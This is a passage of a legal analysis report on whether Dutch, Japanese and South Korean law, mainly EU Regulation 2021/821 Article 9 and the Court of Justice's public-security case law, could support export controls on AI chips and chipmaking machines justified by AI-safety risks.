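# Legal authority for export controls based on AI safety in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

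## Export control law and what an AI-safety reason would be

Export controls are rules that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. States have long used them to keep weapons and the means of making them from hostile governments and terrorists. Since October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, governments have also used them to limit who can build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The United States cannot do this alone because important suppliers are in other countries. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet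 lithography machines needed for cutting-edge AI chips, Japanese firms make other important chipmaking equipment, and South Korea has roughly half of the world's capacity for making DRAM, the working memory of computers.

Governments have mostly justified these controls by citing the risk of foreign military use. An AI-safety ground for restricting chips and chipmaking machines would instead be that AI systems trained on the chips might do great harm no matter who builds them, even if no military is involved. Whether a Dutch, Japanese or South Korean minister could rely on that ground depends on how each country's export control statutes are structured.

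### How an export control is built

Most export control law has three layers. First, a statute sets out the purposes for which the government may restrict exports, called enabling grounds. The most relevant ground here is public security in EU law and the maintenance of international peace and security in Japanese law. Korea's statute ties the power to restrict exports closely to international arrangements. Second, a decree or ministerial order names the controlled items. Third, an authority decides on each licence application.

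The Dutch controls on chipmaking machines follow this pattern. Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821) gives member states the power to impose such controls, and the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree of 2008 refers back to it. In June 2023 the government cited Article 9 in an order requiring licences for previously uncontrolled machines. The Central Import and Export Office processes the applications. In Japan, Article 48 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act covers goods and Article 25 covers technology. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry examines applications and issues licences. In Korea, Article 19 of the Foreign Trade Act authorises the trade ministry to designate items, which appear in annexes to a public notice.

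An AI-safety reason could fail at any of these layers. The legal ground may be too narrow to cover it, the order may go further than the ground permits, or the licensing office may have no criterion for refusing an application.

A list control requires a licence for every item that meets published technical criteria, such as a machine's precision or a chip's speed, even when the customer is harmless. An end-use control, also called a catch-all control, covers unlisted items and depends on what the buyer may do with them. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's official summary of the regulation, the main triggers for requiring authorisation for an unlisted item are intended use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and use as a component of military goods that left the EU without the necessary authorisation.

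Both kinds of control apply to dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. The lists come mainly from four multilateral regimes, which are arrangements among supplier states: the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods), the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Members agree on entries unanimously and then write them into their own law. This process is slow. According to Allen and Goldston, a new Wassenaar entry can take up to three years, members can typically add one only once a year, and Russia, as a member, must consent. An entry based on the dangers of AI would have to go through the same process, so it matters a great deal whether a government may list items on its own authority.

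### Where "military" enters the law

The word "military" can appear in three parts of an export control statute, and a statute may use it in only one of them.

The reason for an export control can be part of the definition of the item. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* reproduces the EU definition, which covers items that can serve both civil and military purposes and includes those usable for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This definition depends on what an item can do. A chip that analyses hospital scans can also analyse drone footage, so it meets the definition regardless of who buys it or why the government controls it.

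Military risk can also be the legal ground for export controls. A statute that allowed restrictions only to defend against foreign armed forces would exclude an AI-safety reason, however grave the danger. "Public security" is broader, though the courts decide what it covers.

A military end use can also trigger a licence requirement, as in the EU rule on embargoed countries. The authority then needs some indication of that use in the particular transaction, and the item's general capability is not enough.

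The EU's rule on cyber-surveillance shows that a dual-use law can contain a non-military reason for control. Under the regulation, an exporter needs authorisation for surveillance technology that the buyer is likely to use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The technology must be a dual-use item, so the military element in the definition remains. But the reason for the control is to protect people from their own government, and the trigger can be the conduct of a civilian police force. Allen and Goldston describe this power as untested. The EU legislature also wrote it into the regulation expressly, so it is much weaker evidence that a court would accept a reason the legislature never mentioned.

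### Kinds of AI-safety ground

AI-safety grounds differ in who, or what, does the harm, and this affects how easily existing law can accommodate them.

Among the AI-safety reasons, misuse by non-state actors is the closest to what export control law already covers. The fear is that a person or small group will use an AI system to design a pathogen, for example, or to attack a power grid. Rules on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) already address chemical and biological weapons, and Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force* explains that the power in Article 9 extends to public security, "including the prevention of acts of terrorism". But a catch-all control on WMD concerns what will happen to the exported goods, and a chipmaking machine is many steps from any weapon. The machine makes chips, a data centre runs them, a developer trains a model, and a stranger then asks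 the model for help in causing harm that the buyer of the machine never intended.

American regulators have already drawn a similarly indirect connection. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told US citizens and companies that supporting advanced chip production in China could involve support for WMD-related end uses, and that they therefore needed a licence. Allen and Goldston call this a novel judgment and report that US allies do not share it. They think European governments' existing powers would allow the same reading, and that those governments decline to adopt it for political reasons. Both analysts want tighter controls on China, and no court has endorsed their view. Still, a government seeking to justify controls by the risk of AI misuse would probably start from a similar reading.

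Loss of control is a different risk, in which an AI system pursues ends that its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. There may be no weapon or hostile buyer, and the developer may be a respectable company with good intentions. The risk's possible scale and reach across borders connect it to traditional security grounds, because a government could argue that a system trained abroad endangers its own population. That argument has some force under a broadly worded ground but hardly any under an end-use trigger, since the buyer's intended use is innocent.

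Large accidents are the furthest from the traditional grounds for export control. In these cases people remain in charge of the system, but it fails, as when software that balances an electricity network makes an error and a region loses power. States normally deal with such accidents through product safety and infrastructure law in the country where the system operates. To restrict exports for this reason, a government would have to explain why a failure abroad threatens its own security or the peace between states. That would be hard for a blackout confined to the importing country, and somewhat easier for a failure that spread through connected financial markets.

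### Three hypothetical measures

This report uses three hypothetical measures to test how far AI safety alone can justify an export control. In each, the government relies only on AI safety, has no evidence of a military end use, and names no country in the text of the measure. Real governments would seldom rely on AI safety alone, because a minister with a plausible military reason would add it, and the measure might then be lawful for that reason by itself.

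In the machine case, the government requires a licence to export a class of chipmaking machines. Its only reason is that chips from these machines will train AI that could help anyone cause mass harm. The Netherlands and Japan already list such machines, so only the reason is new. The case therefore combines the best-established type of control with the AI-safety reason closest to existing law. If the reason fails here, it is unlikely to succeed in the other two cases.

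The chip case concerns a licence requirement for AI chips above a performance threshold, justified only by the risk that developers lose control of AI systems. The threshold could use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000, and so does a chip that performs 500 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Because TPP depends only on the chip, not the buyer, the rule would apply to careful and careless developers alike, which becomes a problem once a court considers whether the rule goes further than necessary.

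In the single-shipment case, a company wants to send unlisted equipment, such as cooling systems for a data centre, to a civilian AI developer abroad with poor safety practices, and the authority refuses permission. The authority knows more about the risk from this buyer than it would in the machine or chip case. But none of the usual triggers applies, because the developer is not making weapons and has no military customer.

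### What the CSIS study found

In a March 2025 study, Allen and Goldston compared the export control powers of the United States with those of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China. They used official statements and documents and interviewed allied officials. Besides list and end-use controls, they looked at end-user controls, which restrict exports to named companies or people, and at services controls, which restrict what a country's citizens and firms may do for a foreign customer even when the goods involved are uncontrolled. They also examined whether each power existed outside the multilateral regimes and whether it could target a specific country. For list and end-user controls, they checked whether the power covered goods located abroad.

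Their findings for the three countries, as of March 2025, were these:

| | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| List controls outside the regimes | Available and in use | Available and in use | Potentially available since August 2024, not used for advanced chip technology |
| End-user controls | None, apart from sanctions | List of entities linked to WMD or certain military uses | List based on UN Security Council sanctions |
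| End-use controls | WMD, certain military uses, cyber-surveillance | WMD and certain military uses | WMD and certain military uses |
| Services controls | End uses named in the EU regulation | WMD | WMD |

The three countries' export controls are much narrower than those of the United States. None has a meaningful equivalent of the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. None has anything as broad as the US Entity List, a register of companies and institutions that exporters need a licence to supply. None had publicly adopted controls on advanced chips that apply to China as a whole, and none used its export control law to stop its citizens from helping Chinese plants make such chips. South Korea covers part of this gap with a separate law, its industrial technology protection act. According to a Semiconductor Industry Association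 report that the study cites, South Korea has repeatedly used the act to stop firms from transferring technology to mainland China on the ground that the transfer would harm the competitiveness of Korean companies, even without a direct link to weapons.

These gaps have had practical effects. When Japan began to require individual licences for exports of several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in Korea, where the Japanese rule did not apply. Chinese firms also used the delay between the Dutch and Japanese announcements of March 2023 and the start of enforcement that summer and autumn to stockpile. China's imports of chipmaking equipment in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that the study cites. Relocation and stockpiling would also weaken a control based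 on AI safety, and a government that had to prove its measure effective would need to address both.

Allen and Goldston find the allies' powers far narrower than the American ones, but conclude that the allies have "most or all" of the authority they need to tighten controls on cutting-edge AI. They find that administrative capacity and political will are also in short supply. Both conclusions about legal authority can be true only if governments interpret their existing powers broadly. There is some precedent for this. Allied officials told the researchers that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine they used existing powers for restrictions they had previously thought would need new legislation.

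Allen and Goldston did not examine AI-safety reasons, so their study bears only indirectly on the three cases. It suggests that such a reason would have a better chance in the machine and chip cases, which use list controls, because allies have the most freedom with those. The single-shipment case looks harder because end-use controls remain tied to weapons and military uses, although the EU's also cover surveillance.

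### Developments since March 2025

Pressure from Washington has grown since the study appeared. In May 2026, the US government issued guidance on licences for advanced computing exports to Chinese-headquartered entities outside China (Park, 2026, *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*). Congress also took up the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. According to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026), the bill would give allies including the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their controls on China into line. If they did not, the United States would restrict their equipment makers itself. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the proposal went "way too far" and that the Netherlands would urge Washington not to enforce it.

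The bill was not yet law in early December. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed including a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relayed Politico's reporting. The bill particularly targets one of the gaps from 2025, the servicing of machines in Chinese plants. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to do this, including for machines they could no longer sell there.

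None of this has moved the official reasoning towards AI safety. The findings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) cite Military-Civil Fusion, China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. An ally that copied the American controls and their justification would be acting on military grounds.

Analysts also disagree about what allied law permits. Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control Strategy*, which supports the bill, attributes the largest remaining gaps to differences in legal frameworks, whereas Allen and Goldston put more weight on political will. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary critical of the bill, goes further than either and says that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot unilaterally control items outside the Wassenaar lists. If that were right, the machine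 case would fail in both countries regardless of the AI-safety argument. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the licence requirements that both governments imposed in 2023 on chipmaking machines the multilateral regimes did not cover, the Dutch under Article 9 and the Japanese under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. It fits Korea better, at least before the Foreign Trade Act was amended in August 2024. Until then, the Act allowed the government to follow only lists that members of the international regimes had agreed by consensus.

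## Public security as a ground in EU law

When the Dutch government began to require export licences for more chipmaking machines in 2023, it used a power that EU law gives to member states. Whether a minister could use that power for AI safety therefore depends first on EU law. Trade with countries outside the EU falls under the common commercial policy, on which only the Union may legislate. In *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995), the European Court of Justice held that a member state may restrict exports only where the Union has specifically authorised it. A state cannot avoid this requirement by calling the restriction a matter of foreign policy or security. A Dutch export control based on AI safety would need a provision of EU law that covers that reason.

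### How the Regulation divides power

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* splits control over dual-use exports between the EU and its member states. Annex I is a common list, and exporters anywhere in the EU need a licence for everything on it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the annex by delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the European Union objects within two months.

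Article 17 restricts how the Commission may use that power. The list "shall be amended in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states or the Union have accepted in the multilateral regimes or by ratifying treaties. The Commission therefore needs a prior international commitment before it can add a chip to Annex I, and its officials' own view that AI is dangerous is not enough. But Article 17 does not restrict the reasons for that commitment. If the members of a regime agreed to control a chip because they feared losing control of AI, the Commission could still add it to Annex I.

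In practice the Commission has read Article 17 fairly generously. According to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), it adopted seven delegated acts between September 2021 and December 2025, six of which updated the list of dual-use items. Some updates followed decisions of the regimes, and others followed commitments that member states had made, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, "to control additional items uniformly". The second route matters because Russia can block a decision in Wassenaar. A government that wanted an AI-safety entry in Annex I would have to persuade its EU partners, but perhaps not Russia. The wording of Article 17 leaves room for an exporter to object that a promise among some members of a regime is not a commitment accepted under the regime.

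The Commission's power to amend the list ran for five years from September 2021. It renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. In July 2026, after that deadline, the Commission wrote of a "clear need" for renewal and mentioned no objection.

Member states have more freedom under Article 9. A state may "prohibit or impose an authorisation requirement on the export of dual-use items" outside Annex I "for human rights considerations" or "for reasons of public security, including the prevention of acts of terrorism". It does not need agreement in a multilateral regime, evidence about a particular buyer, or the Commission's approval. It must notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and "indicate the precise reasons for the measures". The Commission then publishes the measure. Under Article 10, other member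 states may apply the same list to their own exporters.

The wording helps the case for AI safety as a public security reason in two ways. The word "including" makes terrorism one example of such a reason, so the ground must cover others. Terrorists are also usually private persons, so the legislature's example is a threat from someone other than a foreign army. The predecessor regulation of 2009 had the same two grounds but did not mention terrorism.

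### From AI risk to Article 9

An AI-safety control fits Article 9 if the item is dual-use, public security covers non-military threats from abroad, the threat is serious enough, and the government is not acting for economic reasons.

Dual-use status is the easiest to establish, since it depends on what an item can do and not on the buyer's intentions. A government relying on AI safety alone would still have to be able to name a military use for the item, but this would be easy for advanced chips and the machines that make them.

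An exporter might object that the EU controls dual-use items because armies and weapons programmes can use them, so the reason for a national control must relate to the item's military uses. Official accounts of the Regulation lend this some support. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, in *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, begins its description of the objectives with international peace and security and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction.

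The text of the Regulation counts against that reading, though. Article 9 lists human rights alongside public security, and a human rights concern need not involve an item's military uses. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, the European Parliament and the Council list non-proliferation, regional stability and respect for human rights among the purposes of export control. They also say that closer coordination is needed partly to react to "new risks associated with emerging technologies". Recitals cannot extend a power beyond what the articles grant, but in *Werner* the Court repeated that it interprets a provision by its context and objectives as well as its wording. On that approach, the recitals support a reading of Article 9 that can cover new dangers.

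### What public security means

The European Court of Justice worked out the meaning of public security for exports in three cases from the 1990s. In the first, *Criminal proceedings against Aimé Richardt and Les Accessoires Scientifiques SNC* (1991), a French company had agreed to supply a Soviet purchasing agency with a production unit for bubble memory, an early form of data storage. The unit included an etching machine imported from the United States. The goods were due to fly from Paris to Moscow, but Aeroflot cancelled the flight and a lorry took them to Luxembourg. Customs officers there seized the machine because Luxembourg required a special licence for strategic goods in transit.

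The Court upheld the licence requirement in principle. Article 36 of the EU's founding treaty allows states to restrict trade with each other on grounds of public security, and the judges held that this covers internal and external security. Trade in goods "capable of being used for strategic purposes" may affect public security. The judgment does not define "strategic", and nobody in the case disputed the point, so *Richardt* is better authority for the breadth of the concept than for its limits.

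In *Werner*, a German company wanted to export a vacuum-induction furnace to Libya, where it had earlier built a repair shop with a foundry, but the German authorities refused a licence. They had introduced the licence requirement to keep such equipment out of Libya's missile programme. The Frankfurt court hearing the company's challenge suspected that officials cared more about Germany's reputation abroad than about its safety, and asked the Court of Justice whether concern for reputation was enough to justify the restriction.

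The Court interpreted public security broadly, holding that the risk of a serious disturbance to foreign relations, or to the peaceful coexistence of nations, may affect a member state's security. It added that it is increasingly hard to consider a state's security in isolation, because it depends closely on the security of the international community. The Court also explained why the wide meaning from *Richardt* applied to exports. A narrower meaning would let states restrict trade inside the EU more freely than trade with the rest of the world, which would be perverse. The same reasoning applies to Article 9.

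On the same day the Court decided *Criminal proceedings against Peter Leifer and others* (1995). German prosecutors had charged three men with supplying Iraq with plant, parts and chemicals between 1984 and 1988 without the necessary licences. Leifer argued that a state could restrict an export only if the goods served strategic purposes, and only to protect its own security, so a disturbance of Germany's foreign relations was not enough. The Court rejected this argument for the reasons it gave in *Werner*. An exporter challenging an AI-safety control would probably make a similar argument.

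It is unclear how far these rulings extend to non-military threats. In all three cases the goods had a plausible military use and were bound for a state that the West distrusted. The formal answer in *Werner* concerns products "capable of being used for military purposes", a phrase that describes the goods, not the buyer's plans. Chips and chipmaking machines fall within it. An exporter could still argue, with some justification, that the judges in 1995 had only military dangers in mind.

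Rulings outside export control answer much of that objection. In *Campus Oil* (1984), which *Richardt* cites, Ireland had required importers to buy part of their petroleum from a state-owned refinery. The Court accepted that this could serve public security, because a country's institutions, its essential services and even the survival of its inhabitants depend on a supply of oil. *Tsakouridis* (2010) arose from Germany's attempt to expel a man convicted of organised drug dealing. Summarising its earlier rulings, the Court said that a risk to military interests may affect public security, but so may a threat to institutions and essential public services, a threat to the survival of the population, or a serious disturbance to foreign relations or to peaceful coexistence.

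An engineered epidemic or a crippled electricity grid would come within that list whoever caused it. *Campus Oil* is particularly useful for the loss-of-control argument because the danger in that case, an interruption in the supply of oil, would be just as harmful if a storm or a bankruptcy caused it as if an enemy did. If public security protects the functioning of a society, it seems hard to exclude a danger merely because it comes from a machine that nobody meant to be harmful.

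An exporter could argue that a catastrophe threatening all of humanity is not specifically a Dutch problem, and that global risks are for the Union or for international agreement. Article 9 does not support this reading very well, because it refers to "public security" without adding "its own". The passage in *Werner* on the international community also suggests that a state may act against dangers it shares with others. The Netherlands would still be wise to explain how the harm could reach people within its borders.

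### How serious the threat must be

In later cases the Court has set a threshold for relying on public policy or public security. *Église de Scientologie* (2000) concerned French rules requiring government approval for certain foreign investments. The Court held that a state may rely on these grounds only if there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and that member states cannot determine the scope of the grounds without any control by the EU institutions. The French rules failed because investors could not tell from them when they needed approval. A licence requirement based on published technical criteria would be less likely to fail for that reason.

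The Court used the same formula in *Omega* (2004). The Bonn police authority had banned a company from running games in which customers played at killing each other with laser guns. Germany justified the ban on grounds of human dignity, and the Court accepted this even though other member states allowed such games. It held that what counts as a threat to public policy can vary between countries and over time, and that national authorities need some discretion.

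These cases concern trade and investment within the EU, where the treaty protects free movement more strongly than it protects exports to China or the United States. A government cannot safely rely on this difference to claim that a looser test applies under Article 9. In *Leifer* the Court held that the security exception in the export rules of the time must go no further than the protected interests require, because it departs from the principle that exports are free. The recitals of the present Regulation also place national dual-use measures within the common commercial policy and refer specifically to the current version of those export rules.

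Most of the test is easy to meet for AI. The survival of the population is a fundamental interest of society, and mass death is sufficiently serious. The argument would be about whether the threat is "genuine". For misuse, terrorists have already killed people with chemical and biological agents, so a government has to show only that capable AI systems would make such attacks easier or more deadly. It has less evidence for loss of control, because no AI system has yet caused mass harm by escaping its developers' control. The government would have to rely on experiments, smaller incidents and the judgment of experts who disagree with each other.

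A danger some years away is not automatically outside the public security ground, because the formula the Court used for investment in *Église de Scientologie* does not require the threat to be "present". When a state expels an EU citizen, by contrast, the law requires a threat that is present as well as genuine and serious. In food-safety cases such as *Commission v Denmark* (2003), the Court has also let states act before the science is settled, provided that the risk is more than hypothetical. It is uncertain whether the Court would extend this precautionary approach to public security, and the loss-of-control argument may depend on it.

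In *Leifer* the Court left it to the national court to decide whether security was really under threat, but gave the authorities discretion in choosing the measures they thought necessary. Judges without expertise in AI would probably hesitate to overrule a reasoned official assessment. They would defer less to a bare assertion. A government that has notified "precise reasons" under Article 9 will also find it awkward to offer better ones in court.

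### Economic and diplomatic motives

A state may not use the security ground for purely economic ends, as the Court stated in *Église de Scientologie*. But the Court had accepted in *Campus Oil* that a measure with a real security purpose may also bring economic advantages. In *Xella Magyarország* (2023), Hungary had blocked a foreign-owned company's purchase of a quarry to secure the supply of gravel, sand and clay to local builders. The Court did not regard that supply as a fundamental interest of society.

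An AI-safety control on chipmaking machines would look less suspicious than this, since it would cost the exporting country sales. But if ministers tell parliament that the control will also preserve Europe's technological lead, an exporter challenging the control will quote them. A government would invite the same suspicion if it restricted exports of AI chips but left its own AI developers unrestricted.

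EU law treats diplomatic reasons more leniently. Under *Werner*, Germany could refuse a licence to avoid a serious disturbance to its foreign relations, as long as that disturbance might affect its security. A Dutch government could try to use this rule to justify controls adopted under American pressure, by arguing that unrestricted exports would cause a rupture with an ally on which the country's defence depends. The argument has merit, but it is not an AI-safety reason, because it would work equally well if the ally's fears about AI were groundless. It therefore cannot support the hypothetical cases, in which the government relies on AI safety alone.

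### Human rights and other grounds

The phrase "human rights considerations" in Article 9 is loose. Article 5, the special rule on cyber-surveillance, requires a concern about internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, but Article 9 has no such threshold. On its face, it could allow a state to list an item because of its likely effect on privacy or free expression, without showing that any particular customer will commit a serious violation.

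The AI harms that fit this ground most naturally are those a government inflicts on its own population, such as using facial recognition to track a minority, automating censorship, or using software to pick out dissidents for arrest. A state could require a licence for hardware or software suited to these uses without claiming any military involvement. Existing national measures support this reading. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), the Netherlands requires a licence to broker (arrange sales between other countries) certain dual-use items that could be used for internal repression and are going to Syria. Estonia has a more general brokering rule for unlisted items, with public security and human rights as separate reasons.

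A court would probably expect a restriction on human rights grounds to have some connection with abuse or with a failure to respect rights, so a risk of mass harm alone may not be enough. A government could argue that restricting AI hardware protects the right to life, since European human rights law obliges states to take reasonable steps to protect life, even against private persons and accidents. But this argument would turn almost any danger to life into a human rights consideration and make the reference to public security largely redundant. Human rights could therefore supplement public security in the misuse argument where the feared misuse is repression, but they add very little to the argument about loss of control.

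The general export rules offer another possible route. In *Werner* the Court applied a 1969 regulation that let states restrict exports on a longer list of grounds, among them public morality, public policy and "the protection of health and life of humans". Its successor, Regulation 2015/479, keeps these grounds in Article 10, and the Dual-Use Regulation twice preserves member states' right to take national measures under that article. The "health and life" ground would suit an AI-safety justification very well, and the precautionary case law would then apply.

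However, the legislature chose only two grounds for national controls on unlisted dual-use items. If a state could use the longer list whenever those two proved too narrow, limiting the grounds to two would have been pointless. The clauses preserving the other power also appear in the articles on end use and cyber-surveillance, but Article 9 has no such clause. A careful government would therefore cite health and life only as a fallback.

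### How member states use Article 9

Under Article 9(4) the Commission publishes a compilation of national control lists. The first contained Dutch controls on machines for making semiconductors and Spanish controls on quantum computing, additive manufacturing and other emerging technologies, as Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported. By July 2026 there were three contributors, whose lists Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, summarised:

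| Member state | Main items on the national list |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography, deposition, etching and metrology (measuring) equipment for chipmaking, with related software and technology |
| Spain | Semiconductor manufacturing and inspection equipment, quantum computers, additive manufacturing equipment for energetic materials, ammonium nitrate and related materials, surveillance and interception systems |
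| Finland | High-performance integrated circuits such as graphics processors, with related computers and technology |

The lists apply to all destinations outside the EU's customs territory unless an entry specifies otherwise. They show that member states already treat chipmaking machines and AI chips as suitable for national control. The compilation describes the controlled items but gives no reasons for controlling them, so it cannot show that any government has acted on AI-safety grounds. Publication does not imply the Commission's approval, because the Commission must publish whatever member states notify.

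The Spanish list, which includes ammonium nitrate and surveillance and interception systems, is perhaps the most instructive about the reasons for control. Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser that terrorists have used to make bombs, and surveillance and interception systems raise obvious human rights concerns. Spain's official reasons may have been different, but the list at least shows that Article 9 can cover items whose dangers do not depend on a foreign army. Only three of the 27 member states are represented, which is too few to infer a settled practice.

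In late 2026, Articles 9 and 17 still have their 2021 wording, because the Commission's delegated acts have changed only the annexes. In June 2026 the Commission launched the overall evaluation that the Regulation requires, to identify shortcomings and draw lessons, according to its *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The evaluation is still under way, and a public consultation closed on 15 October. MLex reported in *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) that the Commission said changes might be needed to deal with emerging security threats and reduce the burden on business.

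The Regulation gives the Commission until September 2028 to carry out the evaluation, which is not itself a legislative proposal. Advocates of AI-safety controls could use the evaluation to ask for an express ground, which would remove most of the doubt. If the request failed, exporters could cite it as evidence that the existing words do not cover AI safety, but that argument would be weak because people often ask legislatures to spell out what the law already allows.

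### The machine case and the chip case

In the machine case, the only reason for the licence requirement is the risk of AI misuse. The machines are dual-use, and a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen is close to the example in Article 9. The weak point is that many steps separate the machine from the attack.

The Court has not so far objected to such distance between the exported equipment and the feared harm. The etching machine in *Richardt* would have made memory circuits, and the furnace in *Werner* might at most have helped to produce parts for missiles. But in both cases the state receiving the equipment was also the feared user of its products. When a chipmaking machine is controlled on AI safety grounds, the chipmaker, the data centre and the AI developer may all be innocent, and the harm comes from someone else who misuses the AI system. No ruling of the Court on dual-use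 exports deals with that situation. The nearest parallel is probably ammonium nitrate, which the state controls because of a few dangerous buyers, although nearly all buyers are harmless. The parallel is imperfect because a bomber needs the fertiliser itself, whereas someone who misuses an AI system never handles the chipmaking machine.

The licensing stage is a smaller problem. Under Article 15, the authority takes into account "all relevant considerations", including national foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion to someone else. The European Commission counted 487 dual-use transactions that member states refused in 2024 because of security risks connected with end use. A refusal in the machine case would be unusual, since the buyer's own end use would be unobjectionable, but the list in Article 15 is not exhaustive and the authority could rely on national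 security policy.

An exporter would bring its challenge in a Dutch court, which could refer the interpretation of Article 9 to the Court of Justice. Under existing case law, the government would probably succeed in arguing that its reason counts as public security. Whether requiring a licence for every machine of a given class is proportionate to that reason is a harder question.

The chip case, which rests on loss of control alone, is more doubtful. However, the chips are clearly dual-use, and Finland's list shows that a member state can control such chips under Article 9. The chip case also has fewer steps to explain than the machine case, because developers train AI systems directly on the chips. If the apparent reading of *Campus Oil* and *Tsakouridis* is correct, the absence of a hostile actor does not rule out the control.

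A minister would have difficulty showing that the threat is genuine. The minister could not rely on the reference to terrorism, and the human rights ground would hardly help. The case would rest on a forecast about a kind of accident that has not yet happened on a large scale. A court could accept the forecast if it allowed precaution in matters of public security and the government had assessed the evidence seriously and set its threshold accordingly. If the court wanted proof of a concrete danger, it would strike the measure down, even if it agreed that an uncontrollable AI system would threaten everyone in the Netherlands.

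## The Dutch order on chipmaking equipment and the reasons it gives

Article 9 of the EU Regulation lets member states control dual-use items outside the common list, but national law determines who may use that power. In the Netherlands, the minister for foreign trade can use it by ministerial order, without a vote in parliament. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the minister, signed an order for chipmaking equipment on 23 June 2023, and it took effect on 1 September. The order is the nearest existing model for the machine case. Schreinemacher justified it mainly by military risk, but one sentence of the explanatory note refers to other dangers, and the government has since described to parliament a danger that need not involve an army.

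### From the EU Regulation to the minister's order

The Dutch counterpart of Article 9 is Article 4 of the Strategic Goods Decree, which the government issued under the General Customs Act. As first published in Staatsblad's *Besluit strategische goederen* (2008), Article 4 allowed the minister to prohibit exports of unlisted dual-use goods, or to require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. Staatsblad's *Tijdelijk uitvoeringsbesluit herziening Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2021) added the prevention of terrorist acts to these reasons, to match the new EU Regulation. A 2024 draft decree in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2024), changed two other articles but not Article 4.

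Dutch law therefore has the same grounds for export controls as EU law. The government told the lower house in written answers that the minister may impose a ban or a licence requirement only where the Regulation allows it (Tweede Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2024). The minister can rely on AI safety under Article 4 if it counts as public security under Article 9, but the Dutch decree provides no separate basis if it does not.

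An exporter arguing for a narrower reading has some support in the 2008 explanatory note. In it, the government said dual-use controls aim to keep normally civilian goods from being used to develop and produce weapons, especially weapons of mass destruction. The government also promised "great restraint" in using Article 4. The only example it gave was a case in which other member states had already extended their own lists and asked the Netherlands to do the same.

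Article 4, however, contains none of these limits, and it has always included human rights, which need not involve weapons. By 2024 the government was also describing the purposes of the Dutch rules more broadly. The *Memorie van toelichting* (Tweede Kamer, 2024) lists international commitments on non-proliferation, on regional peace, security and stability, and on human rights and humanitarian law. The government again promised restraint, but a minister can relax that policy, as Schreinemacher did in 2023, when the Netherlands was seeking other member states' support for its controls rather than answering a request from them.

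The decree applies only to goods that physically cross the border, because the General Customs Act has the same limit. Software and technical knowledge sent electronically come under the Strategic Services Act, which had no equivalent of Article 4 until Parliament added Article 2(5), with identical grounds, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 11 december 2024 tot wijziging van de Wet strategische diensten* (2024).

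The Council of State, which advises on bills, had asked the government to justify this power better. It reminded ministers that delegated powers need precise limits and that the basis of a licensing system belongs in an act of parliament where possible (Staatscourant, *Advies Raad van State*, 2024). The government kept the power as drafted, arguing that advanced software and technology reach the market so quickly, and with such serious risks, that a minister must be able to respond without waiting for legislation. A minister could make the same argument for controlling exports because of a sudden advance in AI.

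### What the order covers and who decides on licences

The order requires a licence to export listed equipment from the Netherlands to any destination outside the EU. The list in Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) includes certain lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon, and several kinds of machine for growing or depositing thin layers of material. It also includes pellicles, the membranes that protect the patterned masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography. Related software, technology and specially designed parts also need a licence.

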